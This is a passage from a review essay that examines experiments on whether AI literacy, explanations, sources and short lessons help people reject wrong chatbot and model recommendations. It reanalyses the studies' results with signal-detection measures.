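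Someone who went from never using generative AI to using it very frequently would gain 0.86 points on this average, which is often enough to move up a band without learning how any of it works. The paper's exploratory results cover the type of task and the strength of people's values, but include no comparison of advisor choices across the literacy bands. Such a comparison could show a difference in preference, but not that AI literacy protects people from bad rationales, because the dilemmas had no right answers.

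### What helps readers notice a bad rationale?

In their main experiment, Kim and colleagues tested whether explanations and links to sources could help people without technical knowledge. They gave 308 American adults eight difficult factual questions, each with an answer from a fictional chatbot that was right half the time. The answer came alone, with an explanation, with links to three sources, or with both. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as the chatbot. As before, d′ and c are calculated from the percentages.

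| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was correct | Agreed when it was wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

When people saw only the answer, they agreed with it more often if it was wrong. This is because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible.

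Explanations increased agreement with both correct and wrong answers. They lowered people's threshold for agreeing, but the apparent improvement in d′, the measure of how well people tell correct answers from wrong ones, is only about as large as its standard error, even if every decision is treated as independent. Sources, by contrast, increased agreement with correct answers and reduced it with wrong ones, and the improvement in d′ is about three times its standard error.

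Following the links seems to have helped. When the chatbot was wrong and provided sources, people who opened at least one answered correctly 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for those who opened none. But people chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful anyway. Most people, 189 of the 308, never opened a source. Links may also have influenced people who didn't read them, since 29 participants wrote that they had gone against the chatbot's answer when it gave no sources. Judging an answer by whether it had links worked reasonably well here because the links were real and mostly accurate. With invented or irrelevant sources, it could make people trust a wrong answer more.

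People also agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7 per cent of the time, compared with 83.3 per cent when it was consistent). Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. One response claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share just under half. The researchers didn't assign the contradictions at random, so the three questions may have differed in other ways, but 19 participants wrote that contradictions had made them disagree.

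Even so, about seven in ten people accepted an answer that its own explanation contradicted. They could have noticed the problem with the claim about Brazil by comparing two numbers in the same paragraph, without knowing anything about AI. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect contradictions and highlight them, which may help people who skim. They didn't test this, and it wouldn't help with the other nine explanations for wrong answers, which were consistent and persuaded people most often.

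## Does knowing more about AI help people reject wrong recommendations?

People who do well on tests of both machine learning and mathematics seem to reject more wrong recommendations than most others, though they are still often misled. It is unclear how much of this advantage comes from knowing about AI. Mathematical skill could explain part of it, and among programming students, knowledge of the task predicted good decisions better than self-rated AI literacy did. People who know more about AI also tend to be more cautious in some situations and more overconfident in others.

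### A knowledge test and two picture tasks

In *Misplaced Trust*, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) tested what 175 adults knew before measuring how they used a model's recommendations. Of the 22 multiple-choice questions, three covered logic (including the difference between correlation and causation), eight covered mathematics (including probability and false positives) and 11 covered machine learning (including the difference between training and testing data). Participants could also answer that they had no knowledge of the subject. 76 per cent of them answered the easiest question correctly, and 13.1 per cent answered the hardest correctly.

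Participants then did two tasks. In one, they decided which of two similar-looking animals, such as a leopard or a jaguar, was in a photograph. In the other, they decided which of two photographs showed the larger crowd. They answered 16 questions of each type and got no feedback.

The recommendations came from real image-recognition models, which were right between 72 and 93 per cent of the time when the researchers tested them on the different kinds of animals and crowds. For the experiment, however, the researchers chose questions so that half of the recommendations were wrong.

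Each participant answered some questions without a recommendation and some with only the recommendation. On other questions, they could also watch four short videos, and on the rest they had to watch all four at least once. The videos covered the model's design, its training data, its accuracy on similar pictures and its output for the current question. For questions about animals, this output was the probability the model gave to each of the two options.

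### People followed the model without judging it better

When people saw a recommendation, they gave a different answer 9.5 per cent of the time if it was correct and 28.7 per cent of the time if it was wrong. They could therefore tell correct recommendations from wrong ones to some extent, but perhaps only because they could do the tasks themselves. Suresh and colleagues also recorded how often people who saw no recommendation gave the same answer as the model. The table compares answers given with and without a recommendation, with d′ (discrimination) and c (the acceptance threshold) calculated from the published percentages.

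| Task | Recommendation | Agreed when it was correct | Agreed when it was wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | Hidden | 59.4% | 42.0% | 0.44 | −0.02 |
| Animals | Shown | 90.7% | 78.1% | 0.55 | −1.05 |
| Crowds | Hidden | 72.3% | 28.6% | 1.16 | −0.01 |
| Crowds | Shown | 90.4% | 64.6% | 0.93 | −0.84 |

Showing the recommendation made people agree with the model much more often but did little to help them tell right recommendations from wrong ones. On animal questions, the rise in d′, which measures that ability, was smaller than its standard error. On crowd questions, d′ fell by nearly twice its standard error if every decision is treated as independent, so people may even have become slightly worse at telling them apart. When the model was wrong on crowd questions, people were correct 71.4 per cent of the time without its recommendation and 35.4 per cent with it, so many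 gave up answers they would have got right.

People had good reason to follow the model, because they identified only 58.7 per cent of the animals correctly on their own and the model was usually right at least 72 per cent of the time. If the model had been right 80 per cent of the time and people had accepted its recommendations at the same rates as in the experiment, their accuracy would have risen from 58.7 to 76.9 per cent for animals and from 71.9 to 79.4 per cent for crowds. But half of the recommendations in the experiment were wrong, so accuracy fell to about 56 per cent for animals and 63 per cent for crowds.

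The videos made people agree with the model more but did not make them more accurate when it was wrong. Compared with the recommendation alone, compulsory videos increased agreement by 3.7 per cent for animals, which could be chance, and by 8 per cent for crowds, which was statistically significant. Agreement was also unrelated to the accuracy figure in the videos, and people trusted a model that was right 93 per cent of the time no more than one that was right 72 per cent. This suggests that having an explanation reassured people more than its content did.

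Half of the wrong recommendations came with a warning sign. For animals, the model had given both options very low and nearly equal probabilities, which people could see in the video about its output. For crowds, one or both photographs were dark, blurry or distorted. People rejected 28.4 per cent of the wrong animal recommendations that had a warning sign and 15.4 per cent of those that didn't. For crowds, the figures were 40.6 and 30.3 per cent. However, people can notice a blurry photograph without knowing anything about AI, and they still followed most of the wrong recommendations that came with a warning sign.

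### Which participants resisted wrong recommendations?

Suresh and colleagues combined the logic and mathematics questions into one score out of 11 and counted anyone who got more than half right as high in mathematics. They divided the machine-learning scores, also out of 11, into three bands.

| | Low machine learning (0–3 correct) | Medium machine learning (4–6 correct) | High machine learning (7–11 correct) |
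|---|---|---|---|
| Low mathematics | 59 people | 33 people | None |
| High mathematics | 33 people | 31 people | 19 people |

When they worked without recommendations, the groups did not differ significantly at identifying animals or comparing crowds. When the model was wrong, the 19 people who scored high in both mathematics and machine learning gave significantly more correct answers than three of the other four groups, but not the group with high mathematics and medium machine-learning scores.

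The 19 people were still misled. They agreed with the model significantly more often when they could see its recommendation. When the model was wrong, they did significantly worse with compulsory videos than with no recommendation. The other two displays did not significantly reduce their accuracy, but with so few people, the study could easily have missed a real drop.

These comparisons between groups cover only wrong recommendations, so they don't show whether the 19 were better at spotting errors or just less likely to accept any recommendation.

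Results for the video about the model's output provide some evidence that knowledgeable people did use the information. When a wrong recommendation had a warning sign, people in the higher-knowledge groups tended to reject it more often if they had watched this video, while people in the lower-knowledge groups tended to reject it less often. But only two of the ten comparisons (five groups and two tasks) were statistically significant. In the animal task, people with high mathematics and medium machine-learning scores rejected more wrong recommendations after watching (p = 0.043). In the crowd task, people with low scores in both subjects rejected fewer (p = 0.005).

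### Could mathematics explain the difference?

Nobody in the study had a high machine-learning score and a low mathematics score. This is unsurprising, since machine learning uses a lot of probability and algebra, but it makes mathematics a confound. The 19 may have resisted wrong recommendations because they understood machine learning, because they were good at mathematics, or both.

Some of the other comparisons suggest that mathematics skills matter. Among people with medium machine-learning scores, those with high mathematics scores did better on wrong recommendations when they had to watch the videos (p = 0.0096), but had no significant advantage when they saw only the recommendation. Among people with similar mathematics scores, those with medium machine-learning scores did not do significantly better than those with low ones.

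Knowing mathematics could plausibly help people understand the videos. The animal model divided its probability among 1,000 categories. Suppose it gave 4 per cent to "leopard" and 3 per cent to "jaguar", and so recommended "leopard". Someone who is less comfortable with probability may notice only that 4 is more than 3, while someone who is more comfortable with it can see that the recommendation is weak, even without knowing how a neural network works. The two probabilities are close, and the other categories share the remaining 93 per cent.

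However, one comparison supports a separate role for machine learning. Among people with high mathematics scores, those who also knew a lot about machine learning did better on wrong recommendations than those who knew little (p = 0.028). This doesn't completely rule out mathematics as the reason, because high scores ranged from 6 to 11 correct answers, and the people who knew more about machine learning were probably nearer the top.

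The bands could also have hidden a real effect of machine-learning knowledge. People with three and four correct answers fell into different bands, although one lucky guess could account for the difference. Analysing everyone's exact scores would have made better use of the data. Suresh and colleagues also didn't pay people for correct answers, so those who took care over the knowledge test may have taken more care over the pictures too. They conclude, with suitable caution, that mathematics and logic may be as important as basic machine-learning knowledge.

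The same problem affects the robot experiment, because the computing students had probably studied more mathematics than the online workers had.

### Low scorers who called themselves experts

Suresh and colleagues would have reached different conclusions if they had relied on self-ratings. Before the test, participants rated their knowledge of machine learning from 1 (none) to 5 (expert). Those who then scored low were spread almost evenly across the five levels, and more of them called themselves experts than did participants in either the medium or the high band.

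This comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem, because the low band had 92 people and the high band only 19, and the researchers had deliberately selected participants with a wide range of self-ratings. But the almost even spread of self-ratings in the low band still means that roughly 18 people called themselves experts and then answered at most three of the 11 machine-learning questions correctly. A study that relied on self-ratings would have counted them among its most knowledgeable participants.

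### Knowledge of AI or knowledge of the task?

Knowing how a model works can help people realize that it makes mistakes, but they usually need to know about the task to recognize a particular mistake. Pitts, Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, measured both kinds of knowledge, though only by self-rating. They gave 50 undergraduates in computing courses 14 Python programming problems, and a chatbot offered a suggestion for each. Eight suggestions were sound, and six contained a deliberate flaw, such as a missing parenthesis or a wrong condition in a loop. The researchers had written the suggestions in advance, but a real language model answered any follow-up questions from students.

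Students first rated their programming literacy using six statements about skills such as reading other people's code. They then rated their AI literacy using four statements about the basic principles of AI, its suitable uses in programming, its risks and biases, and how to write effective prompts. Pitts and colleagues then measured appropriate reliance, the percentage of suggestions that students correctly accepted or rejected.

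Students with higher programming literacy relied on the chatbot more appropriately (r = 0.370, p = 0.008). With 50 students, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.10 to 0.59, so the relationship could be weak or fairly strong. Confidence in one's programming (r = 0.333) and enjoyment of thinking hard about programming problems (r = 0.371) had similar correlations with appropriate reliance. AI literacy was not significantly correlated with over-reliance or under-reliance. But with this sample size, the study could reliably detect only fairly strong relationships, so it may have missed a modest effect of AI literacy.

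The correlation with programming literacy came mainly from correct suggestions. More literate students were less likely to reject good advice (r = −0.439, p = 0.001), but they weren't detectably better at rejecting bad advice. Nothing Pitts and colleagues measured beforehand correlated significantly with over-reliance. Students who accepted more flawed suggestions reported more trust in the chatbot afterwards (0.441), but that trust may have been a result of accepting them as much as a cause.

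Good programmers may have rejected good advice less often simply because it matched their own solutions. Weaker students lack that comparison and may reject a sound suggestion because it looks unfamiliar.

It is harder to explain why programming literacy didn't help with flawed suggestions, since a good programmer should be able to spot a missing parenthesis. The result may be due to chance, because each student saw only six flawed suggestions, or students may have skimmed them. The self-ratings may also be inaccurate, as they were in the picture study. Pitts and colleagues tested 18 correlations between six self-rated characteristics and three kinds of reliance. Only the correlation between programming literacy and under-reliance would pass a strict correction for the number of tests.

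The study therefore suggests that knowing the task helps more than knowing about AI, but mainly in accepting good advice. In the picture study, however, the groups were about equally good at the task, and those who knew the most about AI still did better when the model was wrong. Both kinds of knowledge may therefore help. A programmer can check the code itself, while someone who understands a model's probabilities can see when its recommendation is weak even if they can't tell a leopard from a jaguar.

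### Does AI literacy make people more skeptical?

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) surveyed 301 people online for *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, and 63.8 per cent expected people who know more about AI to be keener to use it. All 36 executives they surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim new AI products at customers with higher AI literacy.

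The researchers then found the opposite in most of their seven studies. Six of these used knowledge tests instead of self-ratings. One test had 25 questions, which the researchers wrote and revised with feedback from data scientists and programmers. The other had 17, one for each of the competencies that Long and Magerko consider central to AI literacy. Claude and ChatGPT each wrote versions of these questions, and the researchers chose between them.

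The table shows the five studies that reported a single overall relationship. The correlations are calculated from the published test statistics, and a negative value means people with higher scores were less receptive to AI.

| Participants | Measure of receptivity | Correlation with test score |
|---|---|---|
| 234 undergraduates | Willingness to use a chatbot for four writing assignments | −0.23 |
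| 401 online workers | Reported use of five kinds of AI tool in the past six months | −0.28 |
| 1,006 adults, representative of the US population | Preference for AI over a person for five tasks, such as inventing a recipe | −0.32 |
| 1,000 people recruited online | Agreement with four general statements, such as that AI products make life easier | −0.07 |
| 1,099 online workers | Preference for AI over a person for 26 tasks | −0.19 |

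The relationships are consistent in direction but modest. The strongest explains only about 10 per cent of the variation in receptivity, and the one for general attitudes is close to zero.

Tully and colleagues also compared 27 countries and found a stronger relationship (about −0.60). Their measure of a country's AI literacy combined job titles, programming activity and coursework, so it reflects specialists more than the general public. The relationship weakened when they controlled for human development but remained statistically significant.

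Some of the negative correlation among individuals could come from careless answers. People who click at random will do badly on a knowledge test, and their answers on a five-point scale will average about 3. In the study of past use, the overall average was only about 1.8, so careless participants would have looked like unusually heavy users with little knowledge. Carelessness probably doesn't explain the whole correlation, because the researchers screened participants for attention, and the correlation remained after they controlled for scores on a general-knowledge test, on which careless people should also do badly.

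The researchers think people who know less about AI are more receptive to it because it seems more magical to them. Participants with lower scores agreed more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry", and in one study they reported more awe. But in that study they also considered AI less capable than other participants did and were more afraid of its effects on humanity. A statistical analysis linked their greater receptivity to the sense of magic, but all these answers came from the same questionnaires, so the analysis can't show that one caused the other.

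The final study supports this explanation more strongly because it varied the type of task. The researchers randomly divided 1,006 people into two groups. One group considered ten tasks that seem to need distinctly human qualities, such as writing an opinionated editorial. The other considered ten tasks from the same fields that need qualities people and AI share, such as checking facts and sources for a news outlet.

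People with higher test scores were again less receptive to AI for the more human tasks, but they were more receptive to it for the others. On a scale from 1 to 7, the expected preference for AI of someone who answered five more test questions correctly than another person was about 0.6 points lower for the more human tasks and 0.4 points higher for the others. Higher AI literacy therefore seems to go with wanting AI for some kinds of work and a person for others, rather than with general skepticism.

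This matters for model explanations because many of the systems that provide them do calculations. Predicting whether an applicant will repay a loan looks more like checking facts than writing an editorial. If the pattern extends to such predictions, people with higher AI literacy may be more willing to use a loan model, and their reluctance to let a chatbot write an essay wouldn't protect them from the model's errors.

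None of the studies directly tested whether knowing more about AI helps people reject wrong recommendations. Participants said what they would use or had used, but never had to decide whether to accept a right or wrong output. Tully and colleagues also measured people's existing AI literacy without teaching them anything, so their results don't show that lessons about AI would make people less receptive to it.

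### Does it make people overconfident?

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) studied how well people judge the work they do with AI. Their paper, *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, was later retitled *AI Makes You Smarter, But None the Wiser*. In their first study, 246 Americans answered 20 logic questions from the Law School Admission Test using ChatGPT (GPT-4o). They had to send it at least one message per question. They rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100, and at the end they estimated how many they had got right.

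On average, they got 12.98 right but estimated 16.50. A separate sample of 3,543 people had averaged 9.45 on the same questions without AI, so ChatGPT probably helped. But ChatGPT alone averaged 13.65, so the people using it did slightly worse than if they had copied all its answers. They thought it would have got nearly 18 right without them, and this overestimate may explain much of their overconfidence in their own results.

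Afterwards, participants rated their own AI literacy on a 31-item questionnaire with sections on technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical application. Those who rated their technical understanding higher overestimated their scores more, but the effect was small (r = 0.21, 95 per cent interval about 0.09 to 0.33). Someone whose self-rated technical understanding was one standard deviation higher would be expected to overestimate their score by about 0.8 questions more.

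Fernandes and colleagues summarize this as a link between higher AI literacy and less accurate self-assessment, which is broader than their results. Neither critical appraisal (0.10) nor practical application (0.05) had a statistically significant correlation with overestimation. All three parts of AI literacy were weakly associated with higher average confidence (0.13 to 0.25).

The self-ratings are a more serious problem, because people who overrate their technical understanding may also overrate their scores. This is a real possibility, since some self-described experts did badly on the test by Suresh and colleagues.

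The study also measured whether people were more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones. Their average confidence was 82.5 for correct answers and 77.0 for wrong ones. In pairs of one correct and one wrong answer from the same participant, the participant was more confident in the correct one about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. None of the three parts of AI literacy was significantly related to this ability. People who rated their literacy higher were more confident in general, but not detectably better or worse at knowing which answers to doubt.

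Self-rated literacy was also unrelated to the number of correct answers (the three correlations ranged from −0.06 to 0.06). ChatGPT was wrong on roughly a third of the questions, so people who could spot and correct its errors would have scored higher. This result bears most directly on whether AI literacy helps people reject wrong recommendations, and it gives no sign that it does. The evidence is still indirect, since the published scores don't separate the questions ChatGPT got right from those it got wrong.

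Fernandes and colleagues report that they replicated the findings in a second study of 452 participants, which had its own comparison group without AI and offered money for accurate self-assessment. Newer models would probably answer more of these questions correctly, which would make equally high self-assessments more accurate.

Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* quotes Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, who suggests that AI literacy may be too technical to help people work well with AI. A study of self-ratings can't test this suggestion.

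### Do the two results conflict?

Tully and colleagues found that people with higher AI literacy were less enthusiastic about AI, while Fernandes and colleagues found that they were more confident in work they had done with it. These results are compatible, partly because the studies measured different things. Tully and colleagues tested people's knowledge and asked whether they wanted to use AI, whereas Fernandes and colleagues asked people to rate their own knowledge and had everyone use AI. Someone who is reluctant to use AI could also still overestimate their results after using it.

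The type of task may matter too. Tully and colleagues describe logic as a quality that people and AI share, and people with higher test scores were more receptive to AI for tasks that need such qualities. The same person could therefore refuse to let a chatbot write a love poem but give it a logic problem and be too sure of the answer.

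## Does a short lesson on how AI works help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

Unlike Tully and colleagues, other researchers have given people short lessons on AI and tested the effects. Several of these lessons made people more cautious about AI in some way, but there is little evidence that they made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The most encouraging result comes from a two-hour school workshop in which pupils practised checking a chatbot's responses, and the least encouraging from a trial in which pupils spent about four minutes reading about ChatGPT.

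### A text about ChatGPT

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested Estonian pupils aged 18 and 19 in their last year of school. They randomly assigned each pupil one of two texts. Both began with the same introduction to ChatGPT and its strengths, and the control text ended there.

The lesson then explained that ChatGPT predicts the next word, and gave advice on writing prompts. It covered invented facts, social biases and errors in mathematics and logic, with screenshots of real mistakes, and warned that ChatGPT sounds confident even when it is wrong. It ended by advising pupils to ask the same question several times, ask for the reasoning, and check facts elsewhere. Pupils spent an average of 4.3 minutes on this text and 0.9 minutes on the control text.

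They then solved eight puzzles from a mathematics competition for younger pupils. Each puzzle came with a screenshot of a solution by ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Four of these solutions were right and four were wrong. Pupils decided whether to use ChatGPT's answer, and those who declined chose from four other answers.

Overall, the 36 pupils in the final sample accepted 52.1 per cent of the wrong answers and rejected 28.5 per cent of the correct ones. The table shows the results for each group, with the counts, d′ (discrimination) and c (the acceptance threshold) calculated from the published percentages.

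| Group | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Appropriate responses | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson (19 pupils) | 48 of 76 (63.2%) | 37 of 76 (48.7%) | 57.2% | 0.37 | −0.15 |
| Control (17 pupils) | 55 of 68 (80.9%) | 38 of 68 (55.9%) | 62.5% | 0.73 | −0.51 |

Pupils who read the lesson accepted somewhat fewer wrong answers, but the difference was not statistically significant. The published p-value of 0.236 appears to come from a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in one direction only. A two-tailed test would give about 0.47. The 95 per cent interval is wide, from a fall of 27 percentage points to a rise of 13, so the trial doesn't rule out an effect of the lesson on over-reliance.

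The evidence is clearer that the lesson increased under-reliance. Pupils who read it rejected 36.8 per cent of the correct answers, compared with 19.1 per cent in the control group (p = 0.025). The interval for this difference is also wide, from about 2 to 33 percentage points.

Both d′ and c differ by 0.36 between the groups. If every decision counts as independent, the difference in c is more than twice its standard error, but the difference in d′ is only slightly larger than its standard error. The lesson therefore seems to have made pupils stricter about accepting answers, but it is unclear whether it also made them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The added strictness would matter more with a better model. If 95 per cent of the answers had been right and pupils had accepted right and wrong answers at the rates observed, 79 per cent of the control group's responses would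 have been appropriate, compared with 63 per cent of the lesson group's.

A general aversion to ChatGPT is a plausible explanation for the lesson's effect, especially since the lesson warned pupils that ChatGPT makes mistakes in mathematics and logic, and they were then given puzzles in those subjects. Puppart and Aru doubt this explanation because a general aversion should also have reduced over-reliance, meaning the acceptance of wrong answers. But the lesson group did accept fewer wrong answers, by 7.2 points, and the trial was too small to show that this fall was smaller than the 17.7-point fall for correct answers.

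Decision times also fit a change in caution better than a change in skill. Pupils who took longer over wrong answers accepted fewer of them (a correlation of −0.41), which Puppart and Aru take as support for a link between over-reliance and fast thinking. But pupils who took longer over correct answers also rejected more of them (0.35), so slower pupils seem to have rejected more answers of both kinds. The lesson had no detectable effect on how long pupils took.

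The trial's measure of under-reliance may have made the lesson look worse than it was. A pupil who wanted to work out a puzzle before trusting ChatGPT had to decline its answer first, and the answer then disappeared from the options. If the answer was right, the trial counted this as under-reliance, even if the pupil would have reached the same answer independently. The lesson had told pupils that ChatGPT was no replacement for thinking, so some may have declined correct answers because they were following that advice.

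Pupils who rejected a wrong answer usually didn't find the right one. Across both groups, pupils rejected 69 wrong answers but then solved the puzzle correctly only 22 times. Some errors were visible without solving the puzzle. One solution gave an object a weight of −200 grams, yet 19 of the 36 pupils accepted it.

Pupils who read the lesson felt better informed than the control group about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly better informed about its limitations. Puppart and Aru suggest that pupils may have known the limitations already. The researchers didn't test pupils' knowledge, so they can't tell whether the lesson failed to teach pupils or taught them something that didn't help.

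They also excluded five pupils who read the lesson in less than 30 seconds. This rule could remove pupils only from the lesson group, because the control text was short enough to read in that time. The remaining 19 may therefore have been more conscientious on average than the 17 in the control group. That would usually favour the lesson, but conscientious pupils might also be more likely to solve the puzzles themselves.

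### A workshop on checking responses

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave pupils a much longer lesson that included practice. They studied 116 pupils in one French school, mostly aged 13 to 15. Of these, 76 attended a two-hour workshop, and the other 40 served as a control group.

The workshop first explained how language models produce text, why their responses can be wrong or incomplete, and why fluent writing is no reason to believe them. Pupils then discussed common problems in responses as a class. In small groups, they received a goal and a prompt, predicted whether the prompt would get a satisfactory response, tried it on a chatbot and judged the response. If the response wasn't good enough, they rewrote the prompt or continued the conversation.

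Two days later, both groups had 90 minutes to do six science exercises with a chatbot. Each exercise came with a suggested prompt, which pupils could use or replace. Three prompts contained the information the chatbot needed, and three left some of it out, which made a vague or incomplete response likely. To give an invented example, pupils might have to explain why a plant wilted after someone watered it with salt water, while the suggested prompt is only "Why do plants wilt?" Nobody told pupils that some prompts were incomplete. For each exercise, pupils judged whether the chatbot's response was correct and wrote an answer in their own words. They could also ask the chatbot follow-up questions.

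| Measure | Taught | Control | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted a complete prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% | 0.385 |
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% | 0.022 |
| Discrimination between prompts (d′) | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.150 |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% | < 0.001 |
| Average final score, out of 20 | 11.38 | 10.29 | 0.040 |

The taught pupils accepted fewer incomplete prompts than the control group, but it isn't clear that they were better at telling complete prompts from incomplete ones. They also accepted slightly fewer complete prompts, and the difference in d′, which measures how well pupils told the two apart, could be due to chance. The acceptance rates give a response criterion (c) of −0.35 for the taught group and −0.62 for the control group, so the taught pupils were stricter.

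Clerc and colleagues report no difference in response bias, but they measured it with β, which depends on discrimination (d′) as well as on the threshold (c). The natural logarithm of β equals d′ multiplied by c, so when d′ is small, β stays close to 1 whatever the threshold is. The acceptance rates imply a β of about 0.81 for the taught group and 0.79 for the control group, even though the groups differed in how readily they accepted prompts.

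Pupils' judgements of the chatbot's responses are better evidence that the lesson helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. Overall, pupils were more likely to call a response correct if it came from a complete prompt. The odds ratio between the two kinds of prompt was 2.52 times as large in the taught group as in the control group (p = 0.012). A general increase in suspicion wouldn't explain this, because it would lower the odds of calling a response correct for both kinds of prompt and leave their ratio about the same.

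However, the researchers used the type of prompt as a stand-in for the quality of the response. They had checked that incomplete prompts tended to produce poor responses, but they didn't collect the pupils' conversations, for privacy reasons, so they couldn't mark each response as right or wrong. The comparison also leaves out prompts that pupils rejected, and taught pupils rejected more of the incomplete ones, so the two groups were not judging quite the same responses.

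The large difference in follow-up questions is less surprising, since the workshop taught pupils to continue the conversation when a response was inadequate. The published comparison covers only incomplete prompts, so taught pupils may also have asked more questions when they didn't need to. But the questions seem to have been useful. Among taught pupils who accepted incomplete prompts, answers scored about 5 points higher out of 20 when pupils asked follow-up questions, while the control group showed no such benefit. Pupils chose when to ask, so those who asked may also have been more capable or motivated.

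Taught pupils also seemed better at replacing prompts. When control pupils replaced a complete prompt with their own, their answers scored 4.29 points lower than when they accepted one, while taught pupils' answers scored 1.61 points higher (p = 0.009 for the difference between the groups). The puzzle trial also showed that rejecting what a chatbot offers is useful only if people have something better to replace it with.

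The gain in final scores was modest, averaging 1.09 points with a standard error of about 0.65, so its statistical significance depends partly on the choice of test. Clerc and colleagues used a rank-based test because the scores weren't normally distributed. Pupils could use the chatbot throughout, so higher scores don't show that they learned more science.

Self-ratings again did little to predict pupils' scores. Before the exercises, pupils answered a questionnaire about generative AI, including how reliable and useful they found it and whether they knew ChatGPT's limits. Their answers had a correlation of 0.01 with their final scores, and their answers to a questionnaire on how well they monitored their own thinking had a correlation of 0.04. If the researchers had only asked pupils about AI before and after the workshop, they would have found almost no change.

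The main weakness of the study is that the researchers assigned whole classes to the two groups by timetable instead of assigning pupils at random. They also didn't measure science ability beforehand, so some of the differences could have come from a class having a better science teacher. Pupils in the same class also tend to resemble one another, and the analysis doesn't appear to allow for this, so the p-values may be too small.

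Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the exercises because of scheduling problems at the end of the school year. If these pupils were weaker or less motivated than the others, their absence made the workshop look more effective than it was.

### Why did the two lessons have different results?

The results conflict less than they seem to. In both studies, pupils who were taught accepted less of what they were offered, and neither study found a significant difference in d′. The lesson group's d′ was 0.36 below its control group's and the workshop group's was 0.25 above, but both estimates are uncertain enough that chance could explain the gap between them. The first estimate also concerns decisions about answers, while the second concerns decisions about prompts. The workshop study adds evidence that pupils judged responses better and knew what to do about a bad one.

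Practice is the most plausible reason for this. In the workshop, pupils went through the same steps as in the later test: they looked at a prompt, tried it, judged the response and decided whether to continue. The test covered a new subject, science, but pupils already knew the procedure. The Estonian text mostly gave facts about ChatGPT. Knowing that a model predicts the next word may help readers understand why a solution could be wrong, but not which line to doubt.

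The test in Estonia also gave pupils no chance to use the practical advice in the text. They saw a screenshot, so they couldn't ask ChatGPT the same question again or tell it to explain a step. They had to accept or reject the answer, so reading about ChatGPT's mistakes could only lead them to check the mathematics or become more suspicious. In the French classrooms, a pupil who was suspicious of a poor response could ask a question and still finish with a good answer.

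The errors differed too. A pupil can notice that a prompt leaves out the salt water by comparing it with the exercise sheet, but often has to solve at least part of a logic puzzle to find the mistake in its solution. The workshop may have succeeded partly because it taught a check that requires little knowledge of the subject. It might have done little for pupils facing a solution that was complete and fluent but wrong.

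The workshop also lasted about 28 times as long as people spent reading the text on average, so the two studies can't separate the effect of length from that of practice. Other evidence suggests that neither a short text nor a long course has a predictable effect. Reading can sometimes help. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance among university students using a simulated AI system.

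However, wrong advice can still mislead people who have had much longer training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors, all of whom had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training that included critical evaluation of AI output. They diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

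Doctors who received only error-free recommendations scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 per cent for those who received some flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 8.3 to 19.7. That difference is averaged over all six patients. If the two groups did equally well on the three patients with unaltered recommendations, the errors lowered scores by an average of about 28 points on the other three. According to NEJM Clinician, a medical digest, about 70 per cent of the doctors in each group chose to consult ChatGPT.

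All the doctors in the trial had the training, so it may have prevented an even larger loss. The results show only that doctors were still vulnerable to errors in their own field after a medical degree and 20 hours of AI training.

Age is a less convincing explanation for the difference between the two school studies, because the lesson didn't help the older pupils, who would be expected to reason better. They may have had more experience with ChatGPT and so less to learn about its limits, but neither study tested this.

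The difference could also come from the studies' size and design. The Estonian trial assigned pupils at random, which makes it better for judging cause, but 36 pupils are too few to estimate the effects well. The French study had more than three times as many pupils, but differences between classes are more likely to have affected its results. A new study could show which of these explanations is right by randomly assigning pupils to the text or the workshop, then testing them all on both fixed answers and live conversations.

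### Explaining to adults how language models work

Larger randomized trials with adults have found similarly limited changes. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared three videos, each under five minutes long. One presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text, one presented them as tools and described what they are good for, and one presented them as companions. A fourth group watched no video.

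In the second of the two experiments, 604 people answered eight factual questions with the help of responses from a fictional chatbot called Theta. Theta was right half the time. Half of its responses contradicted themselves, and the researchers wrote these contradictions into both right and wrong responses. For instance, one response first said that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then said that diving there was completely banned.

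The videos made no detectable difference to how often people gave the same answer as Theta. Those who saw the machine video did so 75.1 per cent of the time, and those who saw no video 75.8 per cent. But contradictions reduced agreement more among people who had watched the machine video. They agreed with 87.3 per cent of consistent responses and 57.1 per cent of contradictory ones, a gap of 30 points, compared with 23 points across all four groups (85.2 and 62.3 per cent).

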